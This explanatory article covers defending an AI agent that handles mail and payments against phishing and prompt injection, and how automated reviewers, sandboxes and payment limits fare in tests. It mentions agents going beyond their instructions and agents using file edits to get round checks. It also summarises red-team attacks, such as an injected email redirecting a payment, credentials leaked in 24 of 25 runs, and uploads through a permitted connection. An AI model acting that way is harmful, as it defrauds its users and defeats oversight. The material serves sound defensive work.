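Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) ranked EvilTokens, a service built around this method, among the top phishing services by September. It had compromised more than 12,000 Microsoft 365 inboxes at 10,000 organisations, according to Microsoft's figures in Ticong (2026), *EvilTokens Attack Hits 12,000 Microsoft 365 Inboxes*. That is about 1.2 inboxes per organisation, and one can be enough for invoice fraud. If the attacker had taken over the supplier's mailbox, the false account number would have reached Nora from the supplier's real address.

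According to Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, the service charged $1,500 to join and $500 a month, and its AI tools searched stolen inboxes for ways to make money. Microsoft obtained a court order to take the service offline in September, and London police arrested two men, who have since been released on bail.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, lists 17 safeguards and the limits of each in official guidance by Kasselman and colleagues. Codes that expire quickly give an attacker less time, but genuine users still need long enough to type them. Training helps somewhat, and one formal analysis of a related protocol found that a sufficiently careful user could prevent the attack. But Kasselman and colleagues warn that even well-trained people may be unable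 to tell a well-designed attack from an ordinary request.

Kasselman and colleagues prefer login methods that leave less to the user's judgment. Their first choice is logging in on the new device with a passkey on the user's phone, using Bluetooth to confirm that the two devices are near each other. NIST allows a range of up to 240 metres for this connection, so the check stops an attacker in another country but not necessarily one in the same building. Their next choice is a protocol in which the service sends a request to a phone the user has already registered. An attacker can still trigger unwanted push requests, but can't send a code to thousands of strangers and wait for someone to enter it. They advise avoiding device codes for sensitive or business-critical accounts, using them only when the device can't support anything better, and adding other safeguards.

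Many organisations don't need device codes. Walton (2026), in *Revisiting sound guidance*, recommends turning them off wherever possible and limiting exceptions to approved devices. He also warns that resetting a victim's password doesn't remove the attacker, whose device stays logged in until someone ends its sessions.

In consent phishing, the login page is also real, but the attacker owns the app that requests access. Nora's mail provider shows her a screen where she can allow the app to read her messages. If she agrees, the provider gives the app an access token, so the attacker never needs her password. Most such screens use OAuth, a standard that lets one app use data held by another.

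People who use AI agents see many of these screens, because connecting an agent to a mailbox or calendar usually requires one. A useful agent requests the same permissions an attacker wants, such as reading and sending all mail. A company can reduce the risk by letting staff connect only approved apps and by regularly reviewing which apps have access. Nora could likewise keep a short list of the apps she uses and refuse requests from any others.

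### The weaker way in

If an account accepts either a passkey or a password with a text-message code, an attacker can target the password and code. A fake site can show Nora a message that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for her password and a code instead. The attacker can then use these to log in without compromising the passkey. The passkey fully protects the account only if Nora can turn off the login methods that a fake site can relay.

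Among fallback methods, NIST prohibits email as a second channel for login codes and voice comparison as a biometric check. It allows codes by text message and phone call but places them in a restricted category. A service that uses them must offer an alternative, explain the risks and plan for when they are no longer acceptable. NIST also says services should look for warning signs, such as a recent SIM card change, before sending a code to a phone number.

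The ban on email doesn't cover recovery codes, which let people back into an account when they can no longer log in. NIST considers these codes separate from authentication. The exception is practical because someone who has lost their phone may only have access to their email. But if a service requires only one email to reset an account, whoever controls the mailbox can take over the account without touching its passkey. The attackers who tricked help desks into replacing a second login factor exploited the same weakness.

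Making recovery harder for attackers can also lock out real owners, so the best remedy is to need recovery less often. Nora could register two security keys and keep one in a safe, so that losing the other wouldn't lock her out. A synced passkey also survives the loss of a phone, but the cloud account that stores it needs equally strong protection. When someone tries to recover an important account, the service can notify the owner through every contact it has and wait a day or two before allowing payments. This gives a victim time to object, though it also delays honest owners.

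### One agent, two channels

Suppose Nora's bank sends login codes to her phone so that a thief who takes over her computer can't log in. Her text messages also appear on her computer, and she lets her agent read them so that it can deal with delivery notices. The agent can now open the bank's website, request a code, read it and type it in. The bank still sends the code over a separate channel, but the agent has access to both channels.

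NIST's rules allow two channels to end on the same device only if the device doesn't pass information from one to the other without the person's participation. An agent that copies codes from messages into web pages breaks this condition, so an attacker who takes control of the agent through one email can get past both factors. Access to the mailbox may be even more dangerous than access to texts, because many services send their password resets there, including services that Nora never meant to connect to her agent.

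Whether a login method still requires Nora depends on what the agent can reach:

| Method | The agent can log in without Nora if |
|---|---|
| Password | It knows the password or the browser fills it in |
| Code by text message | It can read her messages |
| Code from an authenticator app | It can open the app or read the secret from which the app calculates codes |
| Push approval, with or without a number | It can operate her phone or the approval app |
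| Passkey | Software releases the signature without asking her for a fingerprint or PIN that only she can supply |
| Security key with a button | It can't, because someone has to touch the key |

Number matching helps against repeated requests but not here, because an agent that sees the login page and controls the phone can copy the number as easily as Nora can.

NIST uses the term "authentication intent" for a login that requires the person to respond explicitly each time. This requirement is meant to stop malware from using a login device without its owner's knowledge, and it works against a hijacked agent for the same reason. If Nora's phone uses face recognition, she must also press a button that the agent can't press, because the camera may recognise her while she is using the phone for something else.

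When a user touches her security key, she shows only that she agreed to a login. If the agent asks her to do this so that it can download a bank statement, the session may also let it make payments, so each payment still needs its own approval.

Passkeys protect an agent that follows a link to a fake bank. The agent may judge the page no better than a person would, but the browser won't let it use a passkey there. This protection disappears if the agent can also log in with a password, and it doesn't cover a device-code or consent request on a real website where the agent is already logged in. The safest remedy is to prevent the agent from approving any new devices or apps, so that these requests always go to Nora.

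### Shared login or separate credential

Giving the agent Nora's own login is convenient because it works on almost any website, even those not built for agents. But the bank then can't tell her actions from the agent's, and the agent can do everything she can, such as changing the phone number on file. The login standard also offers her little protection. Temoshok and colleagues state that its safeguards address stolen credentials, not ones that people willingly hand over.

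A shared login is also hard to take back. If Nora changes her password, the agent may stay logged in through an open session, just as an attacker does after device-code phishing. She has to find and end that session, and she may have to log in again on all her own devices.

Alternatively, the service could issue the agent a separate credential linked to Nora's account. The credential could let the agent read invoices and prepare payments but not release them, and it could expire after 30 days. Nora could cancel it without affecting her own login, and the bank's records would show whether she or the agent had taken each action.

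Kasselman and colleagues discuss several ways to limit access tokens, which such a credential could use. Their advice concerns tokens that an attacker obtained by deceiving the user, but most of it applies to agents too:

- **Narrow permissions** reduce what an attacker can do with the token.
- **Short lifetimes** reduce how long the attacker can do it. They help less if the attacker also has a refresh token, which can obtain new access tokens.
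- **Tokens tied to a device** are useless to a thief who copies them to another machine. Someone who controls the original device can still use them.

For a hijacked agent, narrow permissions matter most, because an attacker can use an email to lead the agent to misuse its token without stealing the token. Tying the token to a device doesn't prevent this, and an expiry date doesn't stop the agent from making a payment before the token expires.

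A separate credential reduces the authority an agent can misuse, but the agent remains a confused deputy because the credential doesn't help it recognise whose instructions it is following. The credential's permissions may also be too broad to help much. If a mail provider offers only "read all mail", the agent can still see every password reset email. If setting up the credential takes a single click on a consent screen, an attacker can ask for one too.

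Some services don't offer limited credentials. Nora can sometimes add the agent as a separate user with restricted rights, as she would a bookkeeper. If her bank allows only full customer logins, it is safer to have the agent prepare the payment details and enter them herself. This takes a few minutes per invoice, which is reasonable for three payments a week but not for three hundred.

A separate credential also makes it easier to ask Nora for permission when the agent needs more access than it has. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, has a protocol for such requests called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). Kasselman and colleagues rank it second for logging in across devices. An application asks the service for access, and the service contacts the user on a registered device, where she answers. Nora's agent could use CIBA without seeing her password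 or code. The protocol also allows the service to contact her by email or text, but that would defeat the purpose if the agent reads her messages. The request should therefore go to an app on her phone.

An attacker who knows Nora's customer number might also be able to trigger these requests. Kasselman and colleagues recommend requiring a phishing-resistant login before anyone can start one. They have a human user in mind, but a bank could apply the same rule to agents by accepting requests only from an agent that has proved it holds its own key. Strangers could then no longer flood her phone with requests, and if her own agent did, the bank would know which credential to cancel.

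The agent's credential should never let it change how Nora logs in. The attacker's email may still lead the agent to prepare a false payment, but if the agent can't add devices, replace her phone number or edit her recovery address, the bank's question about that payment will reach Nora.

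## Can a second model or a fixed limit do the job instead?

Nora still has to read the bank's question when it reaches her. In Anthropic's experiment, a reviewing model stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did, so developers can send such questions to a second AI model. They can also set a limit, such as a list of approved payees, so that nobody has to judge the payment when it comes up.

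### How a reviewer works

An automated reviewer sits between an agent and its tools. The agent proposes an action, and the software holds it until the reviewer allows or refuses it. Claude Code's auto mode and Auto-review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both work this way.

Auto mode first applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It then allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. A separate Claude model judges the rest. Auto mode is now the default for interactive coding sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

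In the original design, the reviewer made a quick yes-or-no judgment and then reconsidered anything it had flagged, this time with written reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, this second step cut the share of harmless actions that were blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. It also raised the share of dangerous actions that were missed from 6.6 to 17 percent, in a set of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

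Codex relies more on a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. Auto-review judges only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask a person three times. Without Auto-review, people would have had to answer 720 prompts.

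| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's actions, except simple lookups | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, its actions and relevant tool results |
| What happens after repeated refusals | After 3 in a row or 20 in total, the user gets prompts again | After 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, the agent's turn stops |

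A user can overrule some refusals. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that in Codex, an override covers one retry of the exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse it. In Claude Code, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so a general "go ahead" isn't enough. If Claude Code's reviewer gives no verdict, the software blocks the action, so an attacker gains nothing by making the reviewer crash.

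### What the tests measured

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Outside a test, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as a data leak or financial fraud.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 against each model |
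| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

If the average of 0.09 percent covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so its perfect score is better evidence about the agents than about the reviewer. Auto-review had many more attacks to stop, and successful attacks fell from about 137 to 42. Its result is therefore stronger evidence that a reviewer helps, even though its score was worse. But the sandbox may explain some of the drop, because Codex's mode without a reviewer also removes the sandbox.

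The attacks came from work against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so none of the tested models faced attacks tailored to it. A real attacker can tailor an attack and keep trying. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt but 5 to 6 percent of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. Opus 5 seems more resistant. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 2.0 percent after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. It also reports that no attack succeeded in Anthropic's own 129 browser scenarios, but only with auto mode on.

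Even for attacks of the same kind, testing 72 scenarios can't rule out rare failures. If 4 percent of all such scenarios worked reliably, a sample of 72 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The Auto-review results are also out of date, since OpenAI released a new version about a week before Anthropic published the results.

The reviewer did better in OpenAI's own tests. It refused 99.3 percent of artificial injection cases in three categories, such as stealing secrets, and 90.2 percent when the tests also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional cases it let through weren't serious enough to refuse. They also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to offer guarantees.

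To test auto mode's reviewer, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the attacks the reviewer had missed, and Anthropic improved it, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The reviewer then missed 7 percent of attacks, down from 12 percent.

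That figure includes the attacks Anthropic had studied. On a set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. If the old version had missed 12 percent of this set too, the new one would miss just under 8 percent (half of 12, plus 2 percent of 88). Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks.

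In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), who work outside the company, found much larger gaps in an early version of auto mode. They gave Claude Code tasks with a clear goal but an unclear target or level of risk. Auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the reviewer never received. Among the actions the reviewer did judge, it missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones.

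These tasks were deliberately difficult and contained no attacks, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. Anthropic has also changed the reviewer since. But the tasks do resemble Nora's request, which left out the account number.

*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August. Rehberger says the attack works 80 percent of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the reviewer blocked Claude's attempt. Rehberger and Willison conclude that an agent that might attract attackers should run in a sandbox with restricted network access.

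### When both models read the same email

If the reviewer reads everything the agent has read, a sentence that deceives the agent may deceive the reviewer too. The agent and its reviewer may also share weaknesses, because Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models as reviewers.

Anthropic responds to this objection by giving the reviewer less text. Its reviewer receives no tool results, so it wouldn't read the attacker's email. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for a bad action. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer became worse at recognising actions that went too far. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the reviewer blocked things that users had plainly requested.

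The attacker can still influence the reviewer through the agent's choice of action. Anthropic acknowledges that text which hijacks the agent may also get past the reviewer if the resulting action looks safe and fits the user's request. Paying the invoice fits Nora's request. She hadn't mentioned either account number, so a reviewer that hadn't seen the email couldn't tell the attacker's from the supplier's. Auto-review might notice that the attacker's number came from an unexpected email, but that email could also mislead it.

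More facts help the reviewer if they come from a source the attacker can't write to. Before running a command that could destroy unsaved changes to code, Claude Code checks whether there are any and gives the reviewer the result. For Nora's payment, trusted code could look up the supplier's earlier payments and report that the account number is new. But the same code could then hold the payment without asking a model.

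### Limits on what the agent can reach

A reviewer that relies on the user's wishes also has little evidence of an attack when the attacker has deceived the user. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a task that contained a harmful request among ordinary steps. Claude leaked login credentials in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the files and network addresses Claude could reach would have prevented this.

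Such limits can also save people work. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84 percent because the agent could work freely inside it. But isolation has drawbacks. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Companies' security software also couldn't monitor what happened inside it.

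An attack can get around a sandbox by using a connection the sandbox permits. Cowork had to be able to contact Anthropic's servers, and an attack used this connection to upload a user's files to the attacker's account there. Anthropic now treats permission to contact a website as permission to use everything that website offers, and it has changed Cowork to accept only requests that carry the session's own credentials. Nora has the same problem with her bank. A sandbox that lets her agent reach the bank also lets it order any payment the bank will accept, so she needs limits on the payments themselves.

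| Limit | What happens to the attacker's 4,800 euros | What it costs Nora |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can pay only accounts on a list it can't edit | The payment fails | She has to add new suppliers and changed account numbers herself |
| The agent can spend at most 5,000 euros a week | The payment succeeds, but a second one fails | She has to make larger payments herself |
| Payments to new accounts wait two days | The money leaves after two days unless someone cancels | New suppliers have to wait |
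| The agent can prepare payments but not release them | The money stays until Nora releases it | She has to approve every payment |

The payee list again protects Nora best, but the attacker may try to get added to it, so she should call the supplier back before she changes an entry.

A spending cap is less useful for invoices because it has to be higher than the largest bill Nora wants the agent to pay. It works better for an agent that buys office supplies, because 100 euros a week might cover every normal purchase.

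An email demanding immediate payment might pressure Nora or the agent, but it can't shorten a fixed delay. The delay only postpones the loss, though, unless someone uses the time to check the payment. Two days would be enough for Nora's colleague Tom to phone the supplier, and the warning about the waiting payment should reach him without passing through the agent. Most invoices allow weeks for payment, so the wait usually does little harm, but it would be impractical for a train ticket that the agent has to buy this morning.

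It's safer still if someone can undo the action. An agent can save an email as a draft instead of sending it, or move a file to the bin instead of deleting it. Cowork can give the agent permission to change files in a folder but not delete them. But restoring a file may not undo the harm if another program has already acted on the changed version. Auto mode skips checking most project edits, partly because developers can review them afterwards, yet Ji and colleagues found that agents used such edits to achieve the same effects as risky commands.

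Many rules people want are also hard to turn into fixed limits. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's project instruction files. It used an automated classifier to estimate that the program's built-in controls could enforce 16.6 percent of them, but a comparison with human judgments showed that the estimate was too high. A control can block a particular command or folder, but a rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains. Payments are easier to limit because the payee and amount have their own fields. For rules about content, an imperfect reviewer may be the best automatic check.

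### Making the plan before reading the email

A payee list limits the damage after the attacker's email has misled the agent. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is meant to keep such text from choosing the agent's actions at all. It divides the work between two models and labels data from untrusted sources, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. Nora's payment could work like this:

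1. The planning model reads Nora's request, but none of her mail, and writes a plan: find the invoice, get the account number and pay 4,800 euros.
2. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the mail and returns the account number.
3. Ordinary code carries out the plan and labels the number as coming from an email.
4. Before the payment, the code checks the label against a policy, such as "pay only account numbers from Nora's own list".

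*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes injections that give the agent a different task from those that supply false data for the right task. Separating the two models protects well against the first kind. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) uses an example from AgentDojo in which a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. A plan written before either model has read the bill contains no step for a second payment.

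Nora's attacker supplies false data instead. The agent would follow the plan exactly and still pay the wrong account, unless the policy in step 4 stopped it. The label shows only where the account number came from, so the policy would also block a payment to the supplier's real account if that number arrived by email. A better plan never takes the number from her mail. Nora has already stated the amount, and the payee list can supply the account, so the attacker's email can't change either one.

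CaMeL can also restrict actions that a sandbox has to permit. If an agent may send email, a sandbox can't stop it from putting private data in a normal-looking message, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out. CaMeL can check where the data came from before allowing the message.

This design makes the agent less flexible. "Pay this supplier 4,800 euros" is easy to plan in advance, but the right steps for "deal with this morning's mail" depend on what the messages say. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has to anticipate what might appear and write a different branch for each case. An attacker could still use a deceptive page to try to influence which branch runs, so the software checks for signs of an attack and stops if it finds any.

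*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a simpler rule, which takes tools away from the agent as soon as it reads untrusted text. If the agent permanently loses every tool that an injection could call, the injection can't cause any extra actions. The proof assumes that each injection attempts only one tool call. A system that refuses every action also counts as secure under this definition, so developers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job. Nora's agent would lose the ability to pay as soon as it opened her mailbox to find the invoice. It could tell her what was due, but she would have to start the payment in a new session that had never read her mail.
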